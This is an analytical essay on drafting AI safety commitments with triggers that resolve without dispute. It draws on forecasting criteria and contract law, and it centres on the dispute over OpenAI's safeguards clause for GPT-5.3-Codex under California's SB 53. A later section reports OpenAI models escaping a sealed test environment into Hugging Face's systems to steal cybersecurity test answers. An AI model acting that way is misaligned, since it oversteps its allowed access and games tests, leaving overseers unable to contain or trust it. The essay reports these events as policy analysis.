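# Writing if-then AI safety commitments whose triggers resolve without dispute

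## What an if-then safety commitment is and what it means for its trigger to resolve

An if-then safety commitment is a promise by an AI developer to take a stated step if one of its models has a stated capability. The step might be stronger protection against theft, a limit on who can use the model, or a pause in its development. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment in September 2024, Holden Karnofsky set out the general form: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to prepare them. In his main example, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must make sure that consumers cannot easily get that help from it.

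If-then commitments appeal to people who otherwise disagree about AI. Someone who expects dangerous models next year can support a commitment because it will soon require safeguards, and someone who expects them never to arrive can support it because it will require little beyond some testing. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025), a talk by the policy director of the testing nonprofit METR, makes this case to sceptics: if they are right, the policy demands no interventions from anyone. But the two sides have agreed only on what follows if the trigger is met. They will later argue over whether it has been met, probably when one of them stands to lose a product launch, so the trigger's wording has to settle that argument.

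### The parts of a commitment

Karnofsky calls the "if" a tripwire; the more general word is trigger. In his weapons example, the trigger is an AI's ability to advise a malicious actor interactively, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. His notes describe the actor as having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. They suggest that a "substantial chance" might mean more than 10 percent. He leaves the threshold for "catastrophic" open and offers the losses from Covid-19 as a reference point.

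A commitment that outsiders could hold a company to needs more than a trigger and a response, though. It has seven parts, and the weapons example fills some of them better than others. (The "weights" in the last row are the numbers that make up a trained model; whoever copies them can run it.)

| Part | What it settles | The weapons example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What must be true of the model | It gives a non-expert a substantial chance of success |
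| Scope | Which models, versions, uses and dates count | Any model the developer deploys or stores |
| Measurement source | Whose test or figure settles the matter | A range of possible tests, with no choice among them |
| Evidence standard | How strong the evidence must be, and who must supply it | A serious effort to draw out the model's best performance, perhaps with a safety buffer |
| Resolver | Whose decision counts | Open |
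| Deadline | When the response must be in place | Before the developer deploys or stores such a model |
| Response | What the developer must do | Keep the advice from determined users and the weights from terrorists, or do without the model |

A dispute would start in the open cells, which are not an oversight, since Karnofsky was writing a primer and treats enforcement as a separate question. One of them is the measurement source. The ideal test, he writes, would give novices the model and basic equipment, tell them to make the weapon, and compare their success with that of a control group, but nobody can run that test. Testers can instead run laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with harmless materials, which is slow and expensive, or ask the model quiz questions about biology, which is quick and was the usual practice when he wrote. A model could pass the quiz and fail the laboratory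 trial. If the commitment does not specify which test counts, the company and its critics can each pick the one that supports their position.

Karnofsky's second paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), proposes six triggers, covering basic and advanced chemical and biological weapons, two kinds of cyber capability, persuasion, and the automation of AI research. (He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies whose policy he discusses.) Four of his five criteria for a good trigger concern the danger: a plausible route to harm, safeguards that are hard to build, very high potential damage, and a capability that might arrive fairly soon. For damage, he looks for a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion.

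Only the remaining criterion affects whether anyone could tell that the trigger had been met. The description should be specific enough to guide the design of a "limit eval", Karnofsky's name for the hardest test that someone could in principle run and use to make a decision. For example, a model might have to guide an amateur through every step of a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Passing would still leave some doubt, since success in a controlled setting does not prove real-world danger. But Karnofsky says that once a model does well on the hardest test available, no better evidence can be expected, and the developer should arguably act as though the model may well have the capability.

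### From company policies to California law

Companies had begun making such promises before Karnofsky's papers appeared. METR worked out the initial idea in early 2023, Anthropic published the first policy that September, and OpenAI followed before the end of the year. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and to assess for themselves whether a model had crossed them. Four more companies joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve published policies by December 2025. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. These documents are generally called frontier safety frameworks, where "frontier" means the most capable models of the day.

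The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California made them mandatory for large frontier developers with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). The governor signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review. Such developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.Law. The requirement covers developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained, or begun to train, a model above a set amount of computing power, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, enforced by the state attorney general, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025).

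The law requires developers to describe how they define and assess their own capability thresholds, but it sets none itself. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) uses its title as the name for this approach, in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and gives public bodies power to check the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have also passed laws based on safety frameworks and transparency. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws with California's.

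A company's policy team may have chosen a phrase for its flexibility, but an attorney general may now want to read it strictly. The statute also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A vague trigger therefore seems to give a company some protection, because the more readings a phrase allows, the easier it is to defend the convenient one as reasonable.

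### Two tests for resolving without dispute

Resolving a trigger means settling, on the evidence, whether a model has met it. Forecasters have worked on the same problem for decades, because a prediction is useless if nobody can agree afterwards whether it came true. Ronald Howard, a founder of the field of decision analysis, gave them a test in *Decision Analysis* (1988). An event passes if a clairvoyant with access to every future newspaper and instrument reading could say whether it happened. Howard later added the most important condition, which is that the clairvoyant knows all the facts but has no judgment.

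The forecasting website Metaculus asks its contributors to apply this clairvoyance test, which it credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* include examples of questions that struggle to pass. One is whether two countries will be "at war", since governments now tend to announce special military operations instead of declaring wars. Another is whether an AI will show a goal that its human creators did not supply. A clairvoyant who knew everything the AI ever did would still have to ask what counts as a goal. Metaculus recommends breaking such questions into several narrower ones. For example, it replaces "Will the US decline as a world power?" with a set of questions, including one about the International Monetary Fund's annual ranking of economies.

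Karnofsky's weapons trigger shows how demanding the test is. "A substantial chance" fails because deciding what counts as substantial takes judgment. "More than 10 percent" helps, but the chance that a certain kind of person would succeed if they tried can't be looked up or measured unless somebody has run the trial. For the trigger to pass, the percentage must measure something specific that will actually happen, such as the share of participants who finish a specified laboratory task in a specified study.

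Unlike the clairvoyant, real readers of a safety commitment have a stake in the answer and have seen far from everything. A trigger therefore has to pass a second test, which is whether two informed readers with opposed interests would reach the same answer from the same record. The forum post *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a bet that failed this test. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for under $100. The bet had a date, a price and everyday wording, but as the deadline approached it was quite unclear what "regularly", "sells" and "restaurant" covered, and they had to find an arbiter to settle the bet and sharpen its terms. Dickens and Shlegeris were betting on friendly terms, and a company with a finished model and a critic who wants it withdrawn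 will look harder than they did for a second meaning.

A trigger can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose a company promises to act if a model ever completes a research project inside the company without human correction. If "project" and "correction" are well defined, the clairvoyant can tell whether this has happened. But the company holds the logs, so two opposed readers working from the public record may never agree. Readers can also agree about a trigger that is too loosely worded for the clairvoyant to resolve, which is easier to miss. Karnofsky points out that loose wording was workable while models did badly even on easy tests, because such models were far from the trigger on almost any reading. That agreement depends on the models being weak, so it disappears as they improve and the commitment begins to matter.

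"Without dispute" is a goal that drafters can only approach, since a determined party can quarrel with anything. Metaculus asks only that question writers try to limit "ex-post quarrels", and it makes this easier by rejecting most questions that would take its staff more than about fifteen minutes to resolve. No serious test of whether an AI can assist with weapons could be resolved that quickly. But drafters can settle the trigger's meaning beforehand, so that any remaining dispute is about facts.

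### Resolvable, well aimed, honoured

A trigger that resolves cleanly may still be a bad trigger. The blog post *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* describes a market on student debt forgiveness run by Kalshi, an exchange where people trade on future events. The rules counted forgiveness only if it came by law or executive order. The relief came by another route, and traders who had read the headline but missed the rule lost money. The post treats this as a case of ambiguity, which seems wrong, because the rule gave a clear answer that no longer matched what people cared about.

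The equivalent in AI safety would be a promise to add safeguards once a model scores 80 percent on a named multiple-choice biology test. With a fixed set of questions and a fixed procedure, any two readers could agree on the result within a day. But as Karnofsky notes, a model that answers questions about biological weapons may still be far from able to guide an amateur through making one. The promise would then require burdensome safeguards for a harmless model. Another model might do poorly on the test but be good at troubleshooting a failed experiment from a photograph, and the promise would not require safeguards for it.

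Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a trade-off between rigor and relevance in forecasting questions. The questions that matter most to policy may take decades to resolve rigorously, while those that resolve quickly are of debatable relevance. They recommend using a cluster of indicators, each closely tied to the long-run outcome and only weakly tied to the others. This advice also applies to commitments, but a forecaster can form an impression from five indicators, whereas a commitment's trigger must either fire or not. The commitment must therefore also specify whether one indicator is enough or all five are needed.

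A company may carry on after a perfectly clear trigger is met, or withdraw its commitment beforehand, as Anthropic did in 2026 with its commitment to pause unilaterally. Some commitments also include exceptions. Karnofsky discusses an "escape clause" that would release a developer if a rival outside the scheme were close to building more capable models. That clause is a second trigger and needs the same care as the main one, because people can dispute what counts as "close to". Painter raises a similar worry about the duties that would replace the original commitment, such as what would count as advocating for state intervention. Good drafting can't make a company honest, but it can make a breach visible, and without that regulators and the company's own staff have little evidence to cite.

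### A commitment that sounds clear

A company might announce a commitment like this invented one: "If a model can do the work of a junior AI researcher, we will stop deploying it until security is adequate." It is short and sounds strict, and most people would say they understood it.

Painter reported in early 2025 that METR had given language models research tasks designed to take a skilled human eight hours, and that the models did roughly as well as the humans did in their first two hours. Models have since gone well past that mark, but the example still shows how two readers can disagree about the same evidence. A critic would say that a model is doing the work if it matches a researcher for two hours and the company can run a thousand copies of it. The company would say that it isn't, because nobody hires a researcher for two hours. Both are using the words normally, so the clairvoyant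 could not choose between them.

Karnofsky's own trigger for AI research is a good deal tighter. It requires AI that can do all the tasks, or the equivalent, of the major capability research teams at a top AI company for a similar total cost. Alternatively, it requires a dramatic acceleration over the pace of progress in 2022–2024. This names a workforce, a cost and a dated point of comparison. "Dramatic" still needs a number, and "top" needs a list. The invented commitment has none of these things, and it leaves at least the following open:

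- Does "a model" include unreleased models, later versions, and a model working with tools or alongside other models?
- Does "can do" mean once or reliably, and with how much human help and at what cost?
- Is "the work" every task in the job or most of them, and does it include deciding what to study?
- A junior researcher at which company, and in which year? The job changes as AI takes over parts of it, so the bar moves along with the thing it measures.
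- Whose test settles the matter, who makes the decision, and which side has to prove its case when the results conflict?
- Does "stop deploying" reach existing customers and the company's own staff, and within how many days?
- Is "security" protection against theft of the weights, against misuse by customers, or both?
- "Adequate" against whom? Guidelines from the research organisation RAND, on which several companies draw, grade security by the attacker it must stop, and keeping out a criminal gang is a much smaller job than keeping out a state.

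The last question concerns a second condition to resolve, though it is easy to mistake for a detail of the response. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), an industry report, distinguishes thresholds for dangerous capability from thresholds for deciding that a model is safe enough to deploy once it has safeguards. The invented commitment contains one of each. Somebody must decide when "until security is adequate" has been met, and a company eager to resume sales will want to decide early.

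Even if the commitment answered every question on the list, it would still be poorly targeted. Much of the danger Karnofsky sees in automated AI research comes from the company using the model to develop its successors faster, and from thieves stealing the weights and doing the same elsewhere. If "deploying" means selling access to customers, the company could stop selling access the day the trigger is met, and so keep its commitment, while still using the model for its own research.

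## When a clause can be read in two ways

The commitment about junior researchers had several kinds of fault, and each needs a different fix. A simpler, invented promise shows the differences: "We will notify the regulator within ten days of any large-scale deployment of the model."

"Deployment" is ambiguous because it has two distinct readings. Like "deploying" in the junior researcher promise, it can mean release to customers alone or include the developer's own use as well. If ten thousand employees use a model that no customer can reach, the developer owes a notice only on the second reading. "Large-scale" is vague. It has a single meaning, and everyone would agree that five users are too few and five million are enough, but the sentence sets no threshold between them. The sentence also has a gap, because it has no rule for a model that thieves copy and run on their own machines.

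The clairvoyant from the forecasters' test would get stuck for a different reason each time. Asked about "deployment", the clairvoyant would have two definite answers and no way to choose between them. Asked about "large-scale", the clairvoyant would know the exact number of users but have no threshold to compare it with. For the stolen model, there would be no rule to apply. Ambiguity is usually the easiest of these faults to fix, because specifying a reading takes only a few words. It is also easy to miss, because a drafter with one reading in mind rarely notices the other.

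### Words, modifiers and conflicting parts

The simplest ambiguity is a word or name that can mean two things. In *Raffles v Wichelhaus*, an English case of 1864, the buyers had agreed to take 125 bales of cotton arriving from Bombay on the ship *Peerless*. Two ships called *Peerless* left Bombay that year, one in October and one in December. The seller's cotton came on the December ship, and the buyers refused it because they had meant the October one. The court found for the buyers without giving reasons. Lawyers usually take the case to show that two parties have no contract if each reasonably meant something different and nothing favours either meaning.

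Proofreading would not have caught this, because the words looked fine until somebody learned about the second ship. A safety commitment could fail in the same way if it names a test that turns out to exist in two versions. The result would be worse than in the cotton case, where both sides could walk away, because a safety commitment that binds nobody leaves the developer free and everyone else without its protection.

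*Frigaliment v BNS*, decided in New York in 1960, was a dispute over the meaning of an ordinary word, "chicken". A Swiss company ordered frozen chicken in two sizes from an American exporter, which filled the order for the heavier size with old stewing birds. The buyer said that "chicken" meant a young bird fit for broiling or frying, and the exporter said it meant a chicken of any age. Judge Henry Friendly heard respectable evidence for both meanings. He dismissed the claim because the buyer, as plaintiff, had to prove the narrower meaning and had not done so.

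It can also be unclear how much of a sentence a modifier covers. Maine's overtime law used to exempt people who did certain kinds of work with perishable food, in a list that ended with "packing for shipment or distribution". A dairy's delivery drivers distributed food but did not pack it, so they had a right to overtime unless "distribution" was a separate exempt activity. A comma after "shipment" would have made it one, but the law had no comma there, so the phrase could be read as covering only packing. In *O'Connor v Oakhurst Dairy* (2017), the dairy argued that "distribution" had to be the last item because the list had no "or" before "packing". The drivers replied that all the other activities ended in "-ing". The federal appeals court found neither argument decisive, and it ruled for the drivers because Maine's courts interpret wage laws generously towards workers. The dairy later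 settled for $5 million, and the legislature rewrote the list with semicolons.

OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), contains a trigger with a similar weakness. A model has High capability in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", "including by" automating entire attacks or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. "Including" normally introduces examples, so a model that made human hackers a hundred times more productive could qualify as High without automating anything. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary written when this version was new, took the trigger to require automation, and so raised the concern that models might massively boost human attackers before meeting it.

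Finally, two parts of a document can each be clear but conflict with each other. In early 2026 the prediction exchange Kalshi asked in a market's headline whether Ali Khamenei would be out as Iran's supreme leader by a certain date. American and Israeli air strikes killed him at the end of February. Traders who had bet on his departure after reading only the headline expected full payment. But the detailed rules made an exception for death, so Kalshi settled the market at the last price before he died. Kalshi said it had designed the rules to stop people profiting from a death, but the headline and the rules gave different results for perhaps the most likely way an 86-year-old with no fixed term would leave office.

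Kalshi could at least answer that its full rules rank above its headlines. OpenAI's framework has no such ranking among its main text, tables and appendices. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group decides, but everyone agreed that the model in the February 2026 dispute was covered.

### How courts choose a reading

Courts have long dealt with clauses that can be read in two ways, and have developed rough rules for them. The rules differ between countries and between contracts and statutes, and judges treat them as guides to weigh against one another.

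Courts begin with ordinary meaning. California's Civil Code, for example, requires judges to read the words of a contract in their ordinary and popular sense, unless the parties used them technically or gave them a special meaning. A party with an unusual reading therefore has to explain why the court should adopt it. Ordinary meaning did little to settle the dispute in *Frigaliment*, because ordinary speakers use "chicken" in both senses.

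They also read the document as a whole, and prefer a reading in which every part has some effect. The Swiss buyer argued that the lighter birds in the order had to be young, since old ones don't come that small, so "chicken" must mean young birds throughout. Friendly was not persuaded, because an order for apples in two sizes could be filled with different kinds of apple. The dairy in Maine had a better version of the argument. It said that if "distribution" meant much the same as "shipment", the word was redundant unless it stood for a separate activity.

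Many documents give reasons as well as instructions. A contract may open with recitals, which explain why the parties are making it, before the operative part, which sets out what they must do. *Ex parte Dawes*, an English decision of 1886, contains the classic ranking of the two. A clear operative part prevails, even over clear recitals that contradict it. If the operative part is ambiguous and the recitals are clear, the recitals determine its meaning. A statement of purpose can therefore help a court choose between two readings of an instruction, but it can't add a condition to a clear one.

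Evidence from outside the document may help too, though courts disagree about when to admit it. Some refuse to consider it if the text seems clear. California's Supreme Court admitted it more readily in *Pacific Gas & Electric v Thomas Drayage* (1968). A contractor had promised to cover the cost of "injury to property", and wanted to prove that both sides had meant only other people's property, not the customer's own turbine. The court held that a judge should consider such evidence if the words could reasonably have the meaning it supports. In *Frigaliment* the most persuasive outside evidence was the price. The buyer was paying 33 cents a pound for the heavier birds when young ones cost at least 35, and the exporter presumably didn't intend to sell at a loss.

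As a last resort, a court may read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, because the drafter could have avoided the doubt and should not gain from it. Judges use this rule most often against insurers and others who present standard terms on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. Courts do not read statutes against the legislature, so the court in Maine needed a different tie-breaker.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

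On February 5, 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and announced that it was treating a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. OpenAI had set out the consequences of that rating in one row of a table in its framework. The row contains the following, slightly condensed:

| Column heading | Contents of the row for High cybersecurity capability |
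|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations |
| Associated risk of severe harm | More cyberattacks, on a larger scale. Also, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, models that could get round sandboxes or monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks |
| Risk-specific safeguard guidelines | Require security controls; require safeguards against misuse, for external deployment; require safeguards against misalignment, for large-scale internal deployment; contribute to cyberdefence |

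A misaligned model works against what its developers want, for instance by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. A sandbox is a sealed environment that limits what a model can reach. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a sequence of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack without a human directing it.

Large-scale internal deployment is the only condition attached to the requirement for misalignment safeguards. Autonomy appears only in the description of the risk. Suppose a company's staff are using a model with High cyber capability but no long-range autonomy. According to the safeguards column, the model needs misalignment safeguards. But if each safeguard is meant to address a particular risk, the model doesn't need them, because the risk from a misaligned model arises only with autonomy.

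OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, adopts the second conclusion in a note. OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that its wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that the safeguards applied regardless of autonomy. It said it had meant them to apply when High cyber capability occurs together with long-range autonomy, and that it would make this more explicit in future versions.

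The note mattered because OpenAI was not claiming to have the safeguards in place. It had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex for about five months, but only after the fact. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, where it has to show that its safeguards are sufficient. If the requirement applied regardless of how autonomous the model was, OpenAI seems not to have met it.

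The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety commitments, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The group argued that OpenAI had deployed the model without the misalignment safeguards and could not prove that the model lacked autonomy. It added that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote after reading the documents that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework and said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It said that the model had shown no long-range autonomy on substitute tests and that its own experts had confirmed this.

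Others sided with Calvin. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the passage unambiguous and also thought the stricter policy was the right one. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which argues the Midas Project's case, reports that Steven Adler looked into the matter separately and read the wording the same way.

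Companies rarely call their own text ambiguous while their opponents insist that it is clear, but OpenAI had a reason to. Ambiguity let it treat a sentence limiting the requirement to autonomous models as a clarification. If the requirement was already clear and unconditional, that sentence would be an amendment, published on the day the company needed it.

### Applying the rules to the safeguards clause

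A published safety framework isn't a contract, and the rules for interpreting contracts may not apply to a company document that a statute makes binding. They are still a reasonable guide to how a neutral reader would interpret an ambiguous clause.

Ordinary meaning favours the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI wrote "Require" followed by a condition that doesn't mention autonomy. In the neighbouring entry on misuse, the condition ("for external deployment") is also inside the instruction. Since OpenAI put conditions there when it wanted them, a reader may fairly infer that a condition missing from the instruction doesn't apply.

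The ranking in *Ex parte Dawes* supports the same conclusion. The risk column resembles a recital because it explains why OpenAI is worried, while the safeguards column contains the instruction. If the instruction is clear, the explanation can't narrow it.

OpenAI's best reply is that the risk column helps determine which safeguards are needed, rather than only offering an explanation. The heading over the safeguards is "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and under the framework OpenAI selects safeguards by first identifying how the "associated risk" could lead to actual harm once the model is in use, then choosing safeguards to address those routes. On this reading, a risk that can't arise needs no safeguard. A separate table, on capabilities OpenAI is still researching, also supports the reply. For long-range autonomy, it lists as a possible response requiring a misalignment safeguards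 report if the model is also High in any tracked category. That looks like the combination OpenAI says it had in mind.

An appendix, however, supports the Midas Project's reading. It lists claims the company can use to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient, and the first is that the model lacks autonomous capability, with tests of long-range autonomy as the evidence. On the Midas Project's reading, a developer with a harmless model can meet the requirement by showing that the model can't act alone. On OpenAI's reading, the requirement applies only to models with long-range autonomy, so the claim would be false of every model the requirement covers. OpenAI could answer that the appendix is expressly illustrative and that drafters often repeat themselves, but leaving the first listed claim with almost no use still counts against its reading.

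The outside evidence is mixed. OpenAI's account of what it meant is weak evidence, because OpenAI published it when it stood to benefit. Drafts or committee minutes from early 2025 would be much stronger. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the early commentary, supports OpenAI better. It lists misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cyber capability, but adds "probably", and a footnote says they may apply only if the model also has long-range autonomy. The commentary calls OpenAI very untrustworthy on safety, so its doubt can't have come from a wish to excuse the company. At least one careful reader saw both meanings before any model had made the difference matter, which makes it hard to accept that the clause was clear.

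Reading the ambiguity against the drafter would then decide the dispute in the Midas Project's favour, because OpenAI wrote every word. A court might hesitate to do this, because it would be imposing a penalty rather than enforcing a contract, and judges dislike penalising people under a rule whose meaning they could not have known. That objection is weaker than usual when the person facing the penalty also wrote the rule. SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which would probably help OpenAI defend what it said about its compliance. The exemption may not excuse the missing safeguards, because it covers statements and the duty to follow the framework is separate.

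Together, the rules favour the Midas Project's reading fairly strongly, but they do not show that OpenAI's reading is unreasonable. A company with good lawyers could defend that reading for years, and by then the model in question would be long out of date.

### A condition with no test

OpenAI could have made its intended meaning clear by writing "for large-scale internal deployment of models that also have long-range autonomy" in the safeguards column. The clause would then have had one reading, but nobody could have determined whether it applied. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it lacked "robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy" and had relied on proxy measures. The one it named was TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands to a computer.

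The rest of the system card contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI said the model's performance in simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found that the model was still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. But when the security company Irregular tested the model on multi-stage attack scenarios under realistic constraints, the model solved none of them. Without a threshold, each side can treat the result it prefers as the important one.

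The autonomy condition also overlaps with the definition of High in cybersecurity. One way for a model to reach High is to automate entire cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction, so a model that reaches High this way comes very close to meeting the autonomy condition too. The condition would therefore matter mainly for models that reach High by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. OpenAI can fairly reply that it had not established that GPT-5.3-Codex could do either, and had assigned the rating because it could not rule them out.

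But Mowshowitz uses that reply against OpenAI. He argues that if a capability the company can't rule out counts as present for cybersecurity, it should count as present for autonomy too. The model would then have needed misalignment safeguards even on OpenAI's own reading. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to treat the two alike, because autonomy is one of the capabilities the company is still researching and has no High level of its own. Still, it would be odd to take precautions over cybersecurity but not over autonomy, which makes the cybersecurity danger worse.

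So the choice of reading also determines who is disadvantaged by the lack of a good test. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI has to show that the model lacks autonomy before relying on that, and it can't do so without a good test. It would have to justify the deployment some other way, such as by better oversight. On OpenAI's reading, no duty arises until somebody shows that the model has autonomy, which also requires a good test, so OpenAI would have less reason to build one.

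### What has happened since

When the complaint became public, the California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law but would not confirm or deny any investigation. The clause came up again in July 2026, after two OpenAI models broke out of a sealed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that the models had worked independently for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were now. Both readings of the clause give the same result for that model. The incident also closely matched the risk described in the disputed row, that a model gets past the sandbox meant to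 contain it.

Soon after the earlier argument became moot, another phrase in the same table proved ambiguous. OpenAI's top cybersecurity level, Critical, requires the company to halt further development. One way for a model to reach it is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. This could mean that a model must have shown it can exploit flaws at every level, including the worst, or only that flaws of any severity count. Johnston thought a plain reading put the models at Critical, but he conceded that the phrase left room for dispute because the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models had met the standard.

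OpenAI has since described an internal model that it designed to work autonomously for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access while it wrote new evaluations. This makes proxy tests look like a weak basis for deciding that a model lacks such autonomy, though it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had it in February.

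Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project made another allegation under SB 53 in September, that OpenAI had failed to publish promised risk assessments for its Astra models, including on loss of control.

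California has also acted, though apparently over other conduct. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September, in an investigation that includes the Hugging Face incident. The attorney general sued on November 15. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) presents the suit as a response to cybersecurity incidents and alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the allegations include deceptive safety claims. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on whether the 2025 framework required misalignment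 safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex.

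## Words of degree, and the choice between rules and standards

OpenAI could have fixed its safeguards clause by choosing one of the two readings, but the word "large-scale" in the invented promise to notify a regulator needs a different fix. Deployments with between perhaps a few hundred and a few tens of thousands of users are borderline cases, where competent speakers who know the exact number still hesitate or disagree. Removing one user never seems to make a large-scale deployment small, yet removing them all one at a time must. Ancient Greek philosophers posed the same puzzle about removing grains from a heap of sand. So nobody can say exactly how many users trigger the duty to notify.

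A dictionary won't make a word of degree precise, because it records how people use the word. If their usage has no sharp cutoff, an accurate definition won't have one either. It will offer something like "extensive", which is just as vague. A drafter can instead stipulate a threshold, such as more than 10,000 users in any calendar week. Drafters sometimes avoid numbers because nothing important changes at the 10,001st user. But even an arbitrary threshold settles the argument, because people can count users. If the drafter uses an adjective instead, people will have to argue about its meaning later, when somebody has money at stake.

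### A suit and an invasion

In May 2025 the prediction exchange Polymarket opened a market on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy, the president of Ukraine, would wear a suit before July. He had dressed in military style since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. An anonymous complaint, *The Fraudulent Resolution of the Polymarket “Zelenskyy Suit” Market*, reproduces the rule. The market would resolve to "Yes" if someone photographed or filmed him "wearing a suit between May 22 and June 30, 2025". The rule named "a consensus of credible reporting" as the source but did not define "suit".

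In late June Zelenskyy wore what 404 Media described as a tailored jacket and a button-up shirt to a NATO summit. According to DL News, traders who had bet on "Yes" argued that a suit jacket, a collared shirt and suit trousers make a suit by most definitions, and that the rule in any case depended on what the media called the outfit. Protos' *Polymarket suitgate* cites a New York Post headline and a post from an official Polymarket account that both used the word "suit". Traders on the other side thought the jacket was too stylised. They also had a precedent of sorts, because in May the token holders of UMA, the system that settles contested Polymarket questions by vote, had decided that a similar outfit was not a suit.

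The market first resolved to "Yes" and then, after nine days and several challenges, to "No". According to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*, traders exchanged $242 million on it, more than 57 percent of that in the last six days, when the market should already have settled. By then people knew what Zelenskyy had worn and were betting on what "suit" meant.

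The complaint calls the rule a "binary logic tree", but a market with only two answers can still depend on a vague word. Polymarket could have defined a suit as a jacket with lapels and trousers of the same cloth, worn with a collared shirt and a necktie. A photograph would settle whether an outfit met that definition, but the definition would exclude some outfits that most people would call suits. Polymarket could instead have resolved the market to "Yes" if at least three of five named news organisations called the outfit a suit, without qualification, within three days. The actual rule combined parts of both approaches, so the two sides could argue about both the clothes and the news coverage.

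Polymarket did define "invade" for its market on whether the United States would invade Venezuela. According to Quartz, the contract required a military offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". Traders had wagered more than $10.5 million, most of it on a deadline of January 31, 2026. On January 3, American special forces seized President Nicolás Maduro from his compound in Caracas in a raid that killed 75 people, and President Trump said that the United States would "run" the country. Polymarket announced that a "snatch-and-extract mission" was not an invasion and that Trump's remark alone did not make it one. The odds fell below 5 percent. The market settled as "No", according to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Sparks Outrage, Settling $10.5M Venezuela Invasion Market as ‘No’*.

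The definition did some good, because on its terms "No" was the better answer. But it replaced one vague word with two others. "Control" has borderline cases (does holding a compound for an hour count?), and "intended" made the result depend on the plans of a president who had just said he would run Venezuela. *Polymarket Withholds Payout on Venezuela Invasion Bet After US Operation* notes that a related contract on US forces in Venezuela resolved to "Yes". This was presumably because it is easier to establish where soldiers are than what their government intends. The invasion contract could have used the same kind of fact. For example, it could have paid out if American ground troops stayed on Venezuelan soil for 72 hours in a row, and stated that a shorter raid does not count.

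### Baselines that drift and baselines nobody can rebuild

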